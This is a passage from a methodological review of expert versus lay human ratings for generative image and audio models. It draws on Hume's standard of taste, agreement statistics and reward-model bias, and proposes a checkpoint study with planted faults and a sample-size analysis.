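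Wang and colleagues also trained a model to predict both groups' marks. Its errors were larger for the experts' quality marks than for the lay raters', and depended more on the type of sound, but its predictions correlated about equally well with both groups' quality marks (0.73 for experts and 0.74 for lay raters). Wang and colleagues suggest that lay raters listen for broad cues such as obvious noise, while experts apply finer standards that vary with the sound. However, larger errors with an equal correlation would also be expected if the experts simply spread their marks more widely.

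Few other datasets allow such comparisons. AudioEval lists four earlier datasets, including MusicEval for generated music and SongEval for generated songs, and none has separate ratings from experts and lay listeners. Researchers can use them to study one panel's preferences, but not to test whether musicians hear faults in a song that lay listeners miss.

AudioEval also lets researchers test whether a reward model's scores correlate better with expert or lay ratings. Wang and colleagues did this for Audiobox-Aesthetics, which was used to train the piano generator in SMART. For individual clips, its enjoyment score correlated better with the experts' ratings than with the lay raters' (0.53 against 0.26), but its usefulness score correlated better with the lay raters' (0.36 against 0.22). Its quality score correlated weakly with both, at 0.28 for experts and 0.31 for lay raters. A correlation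 of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in ratings, so training could raise the quality score considerably without either group hearing an improvement.

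## Judging whether experts give a fairer standard or a different bias

Experts can notice more than lay raters and still be a poor guide to what other people should get. A photographer may correctly notice waxy skin but mind it far more than the people who will use the generator. The argument for following experts anyway is that they detect more, they can say what is wrong, and other people tend to agree once someone points out the fault. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume made the classic version of this argument in *Of the Standard of Taste*.

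### Hume's case for expert judges

Hume argues that tastes seem equal only when the works are close in merit, since nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. People often quote "Beauty is no quality in things themselves" as Hume's own conclusion, but the line comes from an earlier passage where he presents the opposite view, that a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself and so every taste is equally right.

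Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* to explain what good judges have that others lack. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both call the wine good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

Both men were right, although they disagreed and each missed what the other had noticed. Finding the key settled the question without anyone having to trust the tasters' reputation. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the cask, but convincing the others would have been much harder.

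Hume's good judge has sound sense, fine perception, practice, wide experience of comparable works and no prejudice. Such judges are rare, and their joint verdict is the standard of taste. When a critic can't see a fault, Hume suggests using examples the critic already accepts to agree on a general principle, then showing that it applies to the work. He thinks many people have only a faint sense of beauty when left alone but can enjoy a fine stroke once somebody points it out.

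Hume also limits the judges' authority. If a poem's supposed faults give pleasure, he writes, "they cannot be faults", and the critics' rule is wrong. Some differences in taste are blameless because they come from temperament, age or culture. One reader is very sensitive to blemishes, while another forgives twenty of them for one moving passage. These readers weigh faults and merits differently, and Hume sees no standard that could decide between them.

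### Whether experts' detection and reasons hold up

There is good evidence that experts are better at detecting artefacts, at least when artists look for signs of AI and mastering engineers listen for heavy compression. But experts can notice a real flaw and misjudge its cause. The specialist artists in the study by Ha and colleagues sometimes mistook human artists' errors for signs of AI. In one painting of a moonlit bedroom, the shadow of a window latch didn't quite line up with the latch. The specialists attributed this to a generator, but a human painter had made the mistake.

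They had seen a real inconsistency and were wrong only about its cause. Their observation would still have been useful if they had been rating the painting's quality. Lay viewers mistake human works for AI even more often. In the blog test of 50 pictures described earlier, 84% of participants took a picture by the human artist Mitchell Stuart for AI, according to the design magazine Creative Bloq. The magazine suggests that the detailed lighting misled them. Asking raters who made a picture therefore adds an error that asking about the fault itself would avoid.

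Experts' reasons are most useful when other people can check them. Anyone can check a point about the latch and its shadow, but not a complaint that a picture lacks soul. Even a checkable reason may not be the one that led to the verdict. Chen and colleagues compared participants in the blog test by the strategy they said they had used. Those who mainly looked for small errors were 23.4 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made when it was their favourite. The difference was 23.8 points among those who said they took good or creative art to be human work, so looking for errors evidently didn't keep judgements of authorship separate from liking.

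The claim that lay people come to share the experts' verdict is the least tested of the three. None of the experiments described here showed lay raters a fault they had missed and then asked them to choose again. The closest evidence shows that people can learn to notice faults, though they may still not mind them. A half-hour lesson helped intelligence analysts recognise generated images, and app users ranked generators differently when a question mentioned odd or impossible things.

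Raters may also change their votes simply because they defer to an expert. Suppose that 100 lay raters prefer a glossy portrait, and 40 of them switch after an expert points out the waxy cheeks. If 15 out of 100 similar raters switch when the expert points out a harmless detail instead, about 25 of the 40 probably switched because of the fault. The other 60 still prefer the portrait after learning about the waxy cheeks, so it would be hard to call the gloss a fault for them by Hume's own rule.

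Hume suggests that lay people might also come to agree with experts because some florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon grows dull. On this view, a photographer who objects to strong colour is partly predicting that other people will tire of it. The preference tests described earlier were too short to confirm this. Researchers would have to show lay users both versions over several weeks and then ask them again which they prefer.

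### How to identify a good judge without circularity

Critics have long accused Hume of arguing in a circle, in which the best art is what true critics endorse and true critics are the people who endorse the best art (*Hume's Aesthetics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Choosing judges by Hume's five qualities avoids the circle, but then somebody has to decide whether a judge's perception is fine enough or their comparisons are the right ones. Windsor (2023) replies in *Not Circular* that Hume has a way of identifying good art that doesn't depend on the judges' verdict.

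The same circularity can arise when developers recruit raters. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how the developers of HPSv3, a later version of the HPS reward model, chose its training data. Annotators had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists to take part, and only pairs with more than 95% confidence between annotators went into training. High agreement among the remaining raters is partly a result of this selection, so it can't show that the artists' taste was the right one to copy.

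A test with planted faults can check whether raters detect artefacts, because the person running it knows which copy has the clipped peaks or smoothed skin. Like the key in Hume's wine cask, the fault is there whether or not anyone notices it. Hume also says that whether someone has the qualities of a good judge is a question of fact. But the test can't show how much a fault should bother a rater who notices it, because there is no answer key for that judgement.

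### Krippendorff's alpha and the designers who disagreed

If experts applied a common standard, they should agree with one another more than chance would explain. Krippendorff's alpha measures this:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Observed disagreement is how often two raters give different answers about the same item. Expected disagreement is how often they would differ if someone shuffled the answers among the items. For ordered scales, a version of alpha counts large differences more heavily than small ones. Alpha is negative when raters agree less than they would by chance.

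*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) measured agreement among 20 designers, each with at least a year of professional experience designing app screens. Two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced 400 mobile screens from 100 written descriptions. Every designer judged the same 600 pairs of screens, with no option to call a tie.

Two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time and disagreed 37.6% of the time. The answers split almost equally between the two sides, so chance alone would produce disagreement in about 50% of cases. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.376/0.5, or about 0.248. When the researchers also counted whether the designer had called the winner "better" or "much better", alpha fell to 0.104. Much of that fall may reflect how designers used the scale, since one chose "much better" about once in 600 comparisons and another about 560 times.

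Low agreement between individuals doesn't make a panel's result random. If alpha is roughly the correlation between two designers' votes, a standard formula gives the correlation expected between the vote shares of two similar panels of k people:

panel reliability = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With α at 0.248, the reliability of the average rating is about 0.62 for panels of five and 0.87 for panels of 20. A second panel of 20 similar designers would therefore probably reach much the same result. That would show the preference is common among designers, but a shared professional bias would be just as repeatable.

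The designers' reasons help explain the disagreement. Thirteen of them returned to 106 pairs on which the panel had split almost equally, and wrote 1,378 explanations. Some preferred light themes as easy to read, while others found dark or saturated ones more premium. Some wanted a sparse screen with one clear button, and others wanted more options in view. These designers often noticed the same features but weighed them differently. The researchers used GPT-5 to group the explanations, so the themes are a model's summary, but the examples fit them.

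Some of these differences are stable. Peng and colleagues found that a model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's choices better than the same model trained on a pooled set 20 times larger. If the designers had shared one taste and differed only by random error, the larger set should have worked better.

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) studied generated posters, flyers, logos and similar work. Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, compared the output of four recent image generators on nine criteria, with 80 prompts for each. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two people rank the outputs identically and 0 on average when they rank them at random. The share of pairs of outputs that two people put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. The researchers also calculated τ for existing rankings of other things, using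 groups of the same size.

| What people ranked | Raters | Average τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo-style images, HPSv2 test set | Crowdworkers | 0.302 | 65% |
| Whether the requested text appears correctly | Designers | 0.224 | 61% |
| Films | Film website users | 0.216 | 61% |
| Whether the layout matches the description | Designers | 0.182 | 59% |
| Overall preference, given the requested style | Designers | 0.159 | 58% |
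| Sushi | Members of the public | 0.144 | 57% |
| Colour harmony | Designers | 0.103 | 55% |

The designers agreed about as much as people do about films or food, and less than crowdworkers did about photo-style images. They agreed most on whether the requested text was present and correctly spelled, which anyone can check against the prompt, and least on colour harmony. They agreed more than random ranking would produce on all nine criteria. Still, the five designers split three to two on 47% of pairs, where guessing would give 62.5%.

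Designers and crowdworkers ranked different pictures, and one set may have contained clearer winners, so the comparison doesn't show that designers are worse judges. Zhu and colleagues tried to make it fairer by keeping only the four best generators from the older HPSv2 set, but those four may still have differed more than the four recent ones. ImageReward annotators agreed with each other on 65% of pairs, close to the 62% for the designers in DesignPref, but the annotators were judging pictures, while the designers were judging app screens and couldn't call a tie. To compare the two groups' agreement properly, a study would have to give both the same pairs.

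Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the designers fell into groups with opposite tastes. They looked for prompts on which the majority preferred A to B and B to C, but C to A. Random rankings would produce this kind of circle on 21% of prompts, and the designers' rankings produced it on 6% to 15%. The researchers conclude that the designers shared a weak common order, with individual noise. However, if three designers hold one order and two hold the reverse, the majority always follows the three and no circle appears. The test therefore can't rule out a minority with a different taste, and Peng and colleagues' results make stable differences quite likely.

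The designers agreed little even about errors when these were loosely defined. They marked each picture as having no, minor or major "hallucinations", meaning elements that the prompt didn't call for. Alpha was only 0.141 in one group and 0.165 in the other. Individual designers marked between 3% and 26% of pictures as having major hallucinations. Most disagreements were between "none" and "minor", a distinction the instructions based on whether an element was "changed or different from intention". Counting misspelled words would leave much less room for disagreement.

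How much these results weaken the case for experts depends on what Hume's standard requires. Some philosophers think that true critics would never disagree, and the designers fail that test. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* (2024) argues instead that the critics' joint verdict is a standard because it includes blameless differences. If so, a split over light and dark themes is part of the verdict, and reporting only the majority's choice would leave out that disagreement.

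### Prejudice against AI work

Hume's judge has to be free of prejudice, but many people value art less when they believe that AI made it. The Decoder's *People like human art more than AI art* describes an experiment in which two groups of 150 people rated 30 AI-generated artworks, randomly labelled "human-created" or "AI-created". The works with the human label got higher ratings, although the differences in liking and beauty were small. The meta-analysis *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025) found the same pattern across several dozen studies. Believing that AI was involved slightly reduced people's sensory and emotional responses and moderately reduced the meaning they found in a work. The effect varied widely between studies and with the viewers' age.

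In music, labelling a piece as human-made may raise its ratings more than labelling it as AI-generated lowers them. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) reports average liking of 3.15 for music labelled as coming from soundtracks, 2.87 for music labelled as AI-generated and 2.89 for music with no label. The last two didn't differ significantly.

Without labels, the preference can even reverse. Observers in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* preferred AI-generated works to human paintings in a similar style. But hiding the label doesn't stop people from guessing. In a poetry experiment that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, readers who believed a named poet had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher, out of 7, than readers who believed an AI program had. Readers who received no information rated the poems they took for human work 0.89 points higher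 than those they took for AI. How much they liked a poem may have influenced their guess, so the second figure may not measure prejudice alone.

Experts may be more exposed to this bias because they recognise AI work more often. If everyone took one point off each picture they recognised as AI-made, the recognition rates that Ha and colleagues found would lower the specialists' marks for AI images by 0.85 points on average and the crowdworkers' by 0.59, even with identical tastes and equal prejudice. Some artists are plausibly also more prejudiced, since generators compete with them for work, but the studies described here didn't compare their prejudice with the public's.

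Comparing pictures from one generator before and after reward training partly controls for raters' bias against AI images, because both sets are AI-made. If raters recognise both sets as AI-made and mark them down equally, the bias cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the training made the pictures look more typical of AI. Waxy skin may have this effect, and an artist may then object to it more as a sign of AI than as poor texture. Showing the artist a retouched photograph with the same smoothness would help test this.

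### What blind tests of wine and violins add

Wine judges taste for a living or as a serious hobby, but they still contradict themselves when scoring the same wine. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested between 65 and 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four received 30 wines, and three of the glasses came from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges gave all three glasses scores within the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

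Judging thirty wines in one sitting is hard, and few wines in a competition are terrible, so the judges may do better with fewer wines or larger differences in quality. The result still shows why an expert's title can't replace a consistency test with hidden duplicates. Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. If the same is true of images and sound, experts will be more reliable at rejecting bad outputs than at ranking good ones.

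Violins show that an instrument's reputation can exceed the quality people hear in it. According to *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri*, leading violinists still prefer instruments by these two old Italian makers. Listeners have favoured Stradivari's violins over modern ones in blind tests with recordings, where they could switch freely between instruments, but not in blind tests with live performances. The paper questions the live tests because listeners had to compare violins from memory and nobody had matched the loudness.

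That objection is reasonable, given how strongly loudness affects preference, but it doesn't establish that the old violins sound better. The mixed results suggest that experts' confidence in a difference is a good reason to test for it under blind, matched conditions, but a poor substitute for the test. We learn little from wine or violins about detecting a specific fault, because the judges were comparing overall quality and there was no known fault to check their answers against.

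### The objection to one averaged taste

Guo and colleagues argue that rewarding generally attractive pictures works against users who deliberately ask for blur, gloom, clashing colours or roughness. Artists have long used such effects for satire, protest or grief, so a picture can be unpleasant and still be exactly what the user wanted. Guo and colleagues' objection applies to both expert and lay raters when developers turn their votes into a single reward.

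Guo and colleagues took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model add two to four qualities that usually count as bad. Image generators made one picture from each original caption and another from the altered version. The researchers then gave reward models the altered caption and checked which picture scored higher. Another language model, whose answers agreed closely with people's, had identified which picture fitted that caption better.

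HPSv3 scored the better-fitting picture higher in only 38% of pairs, HPSv2.1 in 57%, ImageReward in 76% and PickScore in 85%. CLIP and BLIP, which match pictures to text and have no preference training, reached 91% and 97%, so the altered captions were not too hard to understand. In a narrower test, the researchers edited happy faces to look angry, frightened or sad. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 still scored the happy face higher 81% of the time.

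They found a similar bias with 2,928 real photographs that used effects such as motion blur and grain. For each one, a generator made a picture of the same subject without the effect. HPSv3 scored the generated picture an average of 5.9 points higher than the photograph, on a scale from roughly 0 to 15, although the prompt asked for the effect. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while attractive AI images typically score between 10 and 15.

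Generators trained on such rewards can inherit the bias. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux trained partly on HPSv2.1. About 64% of the time, the picture it produced for an altered caption matched that caption no better than its ordinary picture did. Flux Krea, which a company trained to match its own team's taste, followed the altered captions better than the other Flux versions did.

HPSv3 did poorly even though its annotators had to agree with professional artists, which weakens the case that expert-like raters will solve the problem. The screening may not have caused the poor result, because the reward models also differ in their design and training pictures. But it didn't prevent the narrowness, and discarding disputed pairs will tend to remove unusual tastes along with careless votes.

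The argument that a product should please its users, most of whom like clean, attractive pictures, is a good reason to make such pictures the default but a weak reason to override a request. Someone who asks for "a dog in a park" probably wants an appealing dog, and Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably follow general preferences when the user hasn't asked for anything else. But a user who asks for a grieving face and gets a cheerful one isn't pleased, even if many other people would have liked the picture.

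Guo and colleagues also argue that serving unusual requests needn't make ordinary pictures worse, citing Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image as generators that do both well. They warn of "reversed alignment", in which users learn to want what the generator readily gives them and their later votes reinforce the same taste. This could happen, but it remains a conjecture because their experiments measured models, not changes in users. In their conference poster, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment* (2026), they call for more diverse annotators and a control that lets users set how strongly general preferences apply.

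The same blur can therefore be an artefact in one picture and intended in another. Raters have to see the prompt and judge separately whether the picture is blurred and whether the user wanted blur. Hume similarly says critics should judge a work by its purpose and from the position of its intended audience.

### Whose verdict to follow for which question

Experts deserve different amounts of authority on different questions, even about the same picture or song.

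| Type of question | Examples | Whose answer should count |
|---|---|---|
| A fault with a checkable answer | Does the hand have six fingers? Did the limiter clip the peaks? Is the requested word misspelled? | Anyone who can show that the answer is right |
| A fault of craft | Is the skin too smooth for this light? Has compression taken the punch out of the drums? | Experts in that craft who have passed a detection test |
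| A matter of taste | Should the landscape be vivid or muted? Should the app screen be light or dark? | The intended users, including experts if they are users |

Checkable faults shouldn't be decided by vote. If one sound engineer hears a click and the waveform confirms it, the click is there even if nineteen other listeners missed it. The same applies to a sixth finger that a lay rater finds and an artist misses. Experts find more of these faults, so a developer can have them search for faults and then verify what they report. Users' reactions matter in deciding whether a fault is serious enough to delay a release.

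**Faults of craft** require trained judgement, because no simple measurement can show when skin is too smooth for the light. Experts should judge these faults first, provided that they judge blind, reach the same verdict when shown the same work again, and name the feature they object to. Their agreement matters more here than on matters of taste. If portrait retouchers split evenly over whether the skin is waxy, the developer has no clear expert standard to apply. If they agree that it is, the developer can point out the fault to lay users and remove it if those users then dislike it. If most users still prefer the picture, they and the experts now differ over taste.

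Experts have no special authority on matters of taste. Their preferences are good evidence of what professionals want, which is decisive for a tool sold to professional photographers but much less important for a phone app. If groups of users have different tastes, an average may suit none of them, so the developer should keep each group's results separate. A user's explicit request should override either panel's preferred default.

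## Designing a study with both kinds of rater

Experts and lay raters may disagree because one group misses a fault or because their tastes differ. A developer can find out which by having both groups judge outputs from several stages of the same training run, along with outputs that contain known faults.

Nobody seems to have shown outputs from several stages of training to both expert and crowdworker raters. A search of research on image generators from 2025 onwards found no such study, though older work or work on sound may include one. The nearest precedent is in text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained language models to summarise online posts, using a reward model. It varied the penalty on drift from the starting model to produce lightly and heavily optimised versions, then had paid labellers compare their summaries with existing ones. Light optimisation improved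 the summaries. Heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. The study used only one panel, so it can't show whether professional editors would have objected sooner.

### 1. Save and choose the checkpoints

A study should save checkpoints often, because storage is cheap, but pay people to rate only four or five, ranging from a slight improvement to obvious damage.

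Widely spaced checkpoints can miss the point where outputs start to get worse. In the music experiments by Wang and colleagues, an automatic measure of whether a clip used the requested instruments peaked at update 20. By update 30, it had fallen below its starting value in one of the two runs. In the image experiments by Hong and colleagues, the HPS run began to collapse less than halfway through training.

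It is better to choose checkpoints using automatic scores that were not used in training. A good selection includes one checkpoint from the period when all the scores are rising, one from around the point where the independent scores level off, and two or three from later. *MEND* (2026), which presents a training method for image generators, reports a run with a suitable interval for choosing later checkpoints. Between updates 100 and 200, the training reward HPSv2.1 kept rising while HPSv3, which was not used in training, fell.

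The study also needs some outputs that almost anyone would reject, to confirm that raters are paying attention. In the same paper, training on a predictor of attractiveness produced such outputs, raising the predictor's score from 5.2 to 9.7 while every other score collapsed. For music, a developer can remove the penalty on drift and keep training, as Jonason and colleagues did. If these outputs come from a different run, they are best used as a control and left off the main curve.

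Researchers should choose the checkpoints before anyone rates them, and include some from after the likely best one. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which presents a training method for video generators, compares methods at their best checkpoints but also tracks an automatic score through longer training. That score shows two rival methods getting worse, a decline that ratings of the best checkpoints would miss. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes image generators trained on their own judgements of their output. The researchers saved checkpoints at steps 0, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000, but people compared only the step-2,000 checkpoint with the untrained model, so their ratings can't show when the damage began.

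A study should compare each checkpoint with the untrained model on the same prompt, starting from the same random noise, so that the two outputs differ only because of the training. One training run may be unusual, so drawing outputs from several is safer. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* trained each version five times and showed raters outputs from the run with the median benchmark score.

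### 2. Plant faults of known size

Take ordinary outputs from the untrained model and make copies that differ from them in only one way.

| Change | How to make it | Sizes to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Multiply the chroma of every pixel | 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 |
| Sharpening | Subtract a blurred copy from the picture, then add the difference back | 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the difference |
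| Level | Turn the clip up | 1, 2, 3, 6 dB |
| Clipping | Cut off the peaks, then match the loudness | 1, 3, 6, 9 dB below the original peak |

A small pilot lets researchers adjust these sizes until hardly anyone notices the smallest change and nearly everyone notices the largest. Turning the original down far enough before making the level copies keeps the louder version from clipping.

The pairs with a louder copy are a control, and only these pairs should differ in loudness. If neither panel tends to choose the louder copy, the rating site may be equalising the volume, or the listeners may not be comparing the clips closely.

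*Diffusion-DRF* tested a reward by adding blur, noise or a short freeze to 200 video clips and checking which parts of the video the training signal would change. The damaged regions filled about 10% of the video but received 25% of the signal. No people rated these clips. Giving files with planted faults to both a reward model and a lay panel would show whether they miss the same faults.

### 3. Show both panels the same pairs

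Draw every rater's pairs from the same pool by the same rule. Randomise their order and which output appears on the left, and don't tell raters which output came from the trained model. For an image study, each rater could see:

- 30 pairs from one late checkpoint, chosen in advance for the main test
- 30 pairs from three other checkpoints, ten from each
- 16 planted pairs, covering two faults at four sizes
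- 8 repeated pairs with the sides swapped
- 4 pairs with an obvious answer

That makes 88 choices. Participants in *On Semiotic-Grounded Interpretive Evaluation of Generative Art* (2026) took 14.4 seconds on average to choose between two images, so 88 choices would take about 21 minutes. The same number of pairs of 15-second music clips would take at least 44 minutes to play and need more than one session.

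The experts in that art study judged every comparison, while the lay participants judged a random subset. Random subsets are fair on average, but they leave fewer lay votes on each pair, and the experts get more practice during the study than the lay participants do.

Both panels need comparable equipment, because otherwise a difference between experts and lay raters may really be a difference between studio monitors and phones. For sound, researchers should normalise each excerpt to the same LUFS value and check for headphones by asking raters to pick the quietest of three tones. One tone is slightly quieter than the others, and another has opposite phases in the left and right channels. Headphone users usually pick the right one, but over loudspeakers the opposite-phase tone partly cancels itself out, so listeners tend to pick that one instead. For pictures, researchers should ask raters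 to turn off any night mode and to tell apart patches of nearly equal grey and nearly equal strong red. If most customers will use phones, the study should add a phone test for both panels.

Other irrelevant differences can affect votes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the trained models wrote longer summaries, and controlling for length reduced their preference score by about five percentage points. Clip length and silence at the start could similarly affect votes on audio.

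A study should set its rules for excluding raters before anyone looks at the results. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* included some pairs that contained an image made from an unrelated prompt, and excluded any rater who got fewer than 80% of these pairs right. One of the four raters failed, so recruiting a few extra people is wise.

*ScoreDial* (2026), which presents a way to control visual attributes, repeated eight pairs in its image comparisons with the positions swapped. It excluded raters who chose the same method both times on three or fewer of the eight pairs. This rule catches someone who always picks the top row, but someone who guesses would pass it 64% of the time, and stricter rules need more repeats.

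### 4. Ask for preference first, then for faults

Raters should first choose which output they prefer in every pair, with "no preference" as an option. They should then return to the planted pairs and some of the checkpoint pairs to mark faults. The fault question comes last because raters learn from it what to look for. If it followed the preference question for each pair, it could affect every preference after the first.

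In this second round, raters can draw a box on the picture or mark a moment in the clip, then choose the fault from a list, which should include "something else" and "nothing wrong". The marked location shows whether a rater found the planted fault or happened to choose the right name.

A study should ask raters about both outputs, whichever one they preferred. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* showed raters a list of possible mismatches with the prompt only when they had said that the trained model's picture matched the prompt less well, so the answers can't show which mismatches raters would have found in pictures they favoured. A separate question about visible distortion appeared for every pair.

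The results of that study show why planted faults are useful. Three raters without expertise in generative models compared pictures from two trained versions of the generator with pictures from the untrained model. With undecided answers excluded, they judged that the untrained model's picture matched the prompt better in 68% of comparisons with one version and 74% with the other. The corresponding figures for rendering quality were 54% and 57%, neither clearly different from an even split. The raters saw no distortion in either picture in 87% and 84% of judgements.

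The researchers concluded that training had damaged the meaning of the pictures more than their rendering. That may be right, but these raters might have missed subtle artefacts. The conclusion would be much stronger if the study had included planted artefacts and the raters had found them.

### How planted faults separate detection from weighting

For each planted fault, the second round shows who noticed it and the first shows who chose the clean copy. Call the share of raters who noticed the fault D. Then

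share choosing the clean copy = D × w + (1 − D) × u

Here w is the share of noticers who chose the clean copy, and u is the share among everyone else. If nothing else about the damaged copy appeals to raters, u should be about 50%. For saturation, u may be lower, because people who don't see the lost detail may still like the stronger colour.

In the following invented example, the fault is clipping at matched loudness, and u is 50%.

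| Panel | Notice the clipping | Noticers who choose the clean copy | All raters who choose the clean copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 85% | 82% |
| Lay raters who hear less | 32% | 85% | 61% |
| Lay raters who mind less | 90% | 62% | 61% |

The two lay panels cast the same share of votes for the clean copy, so researchers who collected only preferences couldn't tell the panels apart. The first panel differs from the experts in how well it detects artefacts, and the second in how much weight it gives them.

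Some raters mark faults even in clean clips, so the analyst also has to count marks on clean copies. Suppose experts mark clipping in 80% of clipped clips and 10% of clean ones, while lay raters mark it in 40% and 20%. The experts' d′ is 2.1 and the lay raters' is 0.6. This is strong evidence that the experts hear the clipping better and aren't just more willing to mark faults.

The separation between detection and weighting isn't perfect. Someone who has already rejected a clip may look for a reason and only then notice the clipping, and people who care about distortion may listen for it more carefully. As a further check, the researcher can point out the fault at the end of the study and let raters choose again, using a harmless detail as the control, as in the earlier example of the glossy portrait.

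Planted faults also provide a scale for how noticeable the trained model's faults are. If raters mark over-strong colour in a late checkpoint's outputs about as often as in copies with 1.4 times the original chroma, the two faults are about equally noticeable. The comparison is approximate because training may change colour, texture and lighting together.

### How to read the four patterns

The simplest measure of how much raters like a checkpoint is the share of comparisons it wins against the untrained model. Raters prefer the checkpoint when this share is above 50%. A panel's share can therefore drop from 70% to 60% while the panel still prefers the trained model, and a report should give both the drop and the preference.

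| As training proceeds | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Both panels' liking rises | Training is improving the output | Whether raters mark any one fault more often |
| Both fall | Overoptimisation that lay raters can also perceive | Which panel's liking fell first |
| Only the experts' falls | Lay raters miss a fault, or mind it less | Lay raters' d′ for planted copies of that fault |
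| Only the lay raters' falls | Training has moved towards professional taste, or experts miss or forgive something | What lay raters mark, and whose judgements the reward model learned from |

If both panels' liking rises, the outputs may still have a new fault that other improvements outweigh. If only the experts' liking falls, a low lay d′ suggests that lay raters miss the fault, while a high one suggests that they notice it but accept it. The reverse pattern, in which only lay raters' liking falls, is plausible when the reward came from experts, as with the voice for older listeners described earlier, though no experts rated that voice for comparison.

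One training run can pass through several patterns of lay and expert preference. In the invented colour example from earlier, raising saturation from 1.1 to 1.2 times the natural level increases the share of lay raters who prefer the boosted picture from 57% to 60% and lowers the share of experts who prefer it from 48% to 40%. Beyond 1.2, both shares fall. A study that tested only 1.1 and 1.8 would show a fall in both shares and miss the stage where the lay share rose while the expert share fell.

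Percentages can also mislead when a panel already rejects nearly everything. Between 1.6 and 1.8 in the same example, the lay share drops from 23% to 4% and the expert share from 3% to 0.2%. This makes it look as if mainly the lay raters have turned against the picture, although the experts' underlying liking has fallen further.

### Testing for a difference between the panels

To test whether expert and lay panels differ, analysts have to compare the changes in their ratings directly. Some instead test each panel separately and conclude that the panels differ because the fall is significant only among experts. But lay ratings may have fallen almost as much, or the lay panel may have been too small to detect the fall.

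A mixed-effects model does this while allowing for differences between individual raters and prompts:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × E + c × T + d × E × T + rater effects + prompt effects

P is the probability that a rater prefers the trained model's output. E is 1 for an expert and 0 for a lay rater, and T runs from 0 at the first rated checkpoint to 1 at the last. The coefficient d, on the interaction of panel and checkpoint, measures how much the experts' preference changed relative to the lay raters'. If lay raters stay at 60% while experts go from 60% to 45%, d is log(45/55) − log(60/40), or about −0.61. Using log odds also avoids the problem with percentages close to zero.

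The statistical model should include each rater's general leaning towards trained outputs and how much that leaning changes during training. If it omits the individual changes, hundreds of ratings from a few experts who all happen to turn against the generator can be counted as independent evidence. Prompts need similar terms, because training may spoil portraits before landscapes.

A straight line in T fits badly when liking rises and then falls. A model with a separate term for each checkpoint can follow that shape, and comparing its fit with and without the panel-by-checkpoint terms tests them all together. *Expertise elevates AI usage* compared artists with laypeople using mixed-effects models that had terms for individual participants and stimuli. For choices ranked from worst to best, it used a version for ordered answers, which also suits the answers "untrained", "no preference" and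 "trained".

Because every pair includes an output from the untrained model, a gap between the panels at a single checkpoint shows that training up to that point has changed how much they like the outputs by different amounts. For example, 60% of lay choices but only 45% of expert choices might favour the checkpoint. This comparison is the simplest main test, and the other checkpoints show when in training the gap appeared.

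### How many raters and judgements

Work out the sample size before recruiting anyone. Suppose the study should be able to tell a 60% win rate in one panel from 45% in the other. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each panel needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

independent judgements. That would mean 170 people judging one pair each. In practice each person judges many pairs, and some people consistently lean towards the trained model's style, so their answers partly repeat the same information.

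The within-rater correlation ρ measures this leaning. If ρ is 0.1 and the average win rate is 60%, individual raters' own win rates typically lie between about 45% and 75%. When each rater makes m judgements, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 30 judgements per rater, the factor is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. Each panel needs 170 × 3.9 = 663 judgements, which means 23 raters. The next table gives the numbers for other workloads at the same ρ of 0.1.

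| Judgements per rater | Raters per panel | Total judgements per panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 170 |
| 10 | 33 | 330 |
| 30 | 23 | 690 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 |
| 120 | 19 | 2,280 |

Increasing the judgements per rater from 30 to 120 reduces the number of raters needed by only four. However many pairs they judge, k raters can supply at most k/ρ effective judgements, which for three experts is 3/0.1 = 30. Even with an unlimited lay panel, a study with 30 effective expert judgements would detect the difference between 60% and 45% less than 40% of the time.

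Three-person expert panels, like those in TTA-Bench and AudioEval, are therefore too small to support claims about experts in general. They are large enough if the study only asks what those three people think. For example, a company that wants to satisfy its own three art directors can learn more by showing them more pictures.

The ρ of 0.1 is an assumption to check in a pilot. If each rater makes 30 judgements, each panel would need 14 raters at a ρ of 0.05 and 39 at 0.2. Disagreement about individual pairs counts towards ρ only to the extent that raters consistently favour or oppose the trained model. In *ATune* (2026), which tested automatic photo retouching, one rater matched the majority of the others only 67.3% of the time, but that doesn't by itself imply a high ρ.

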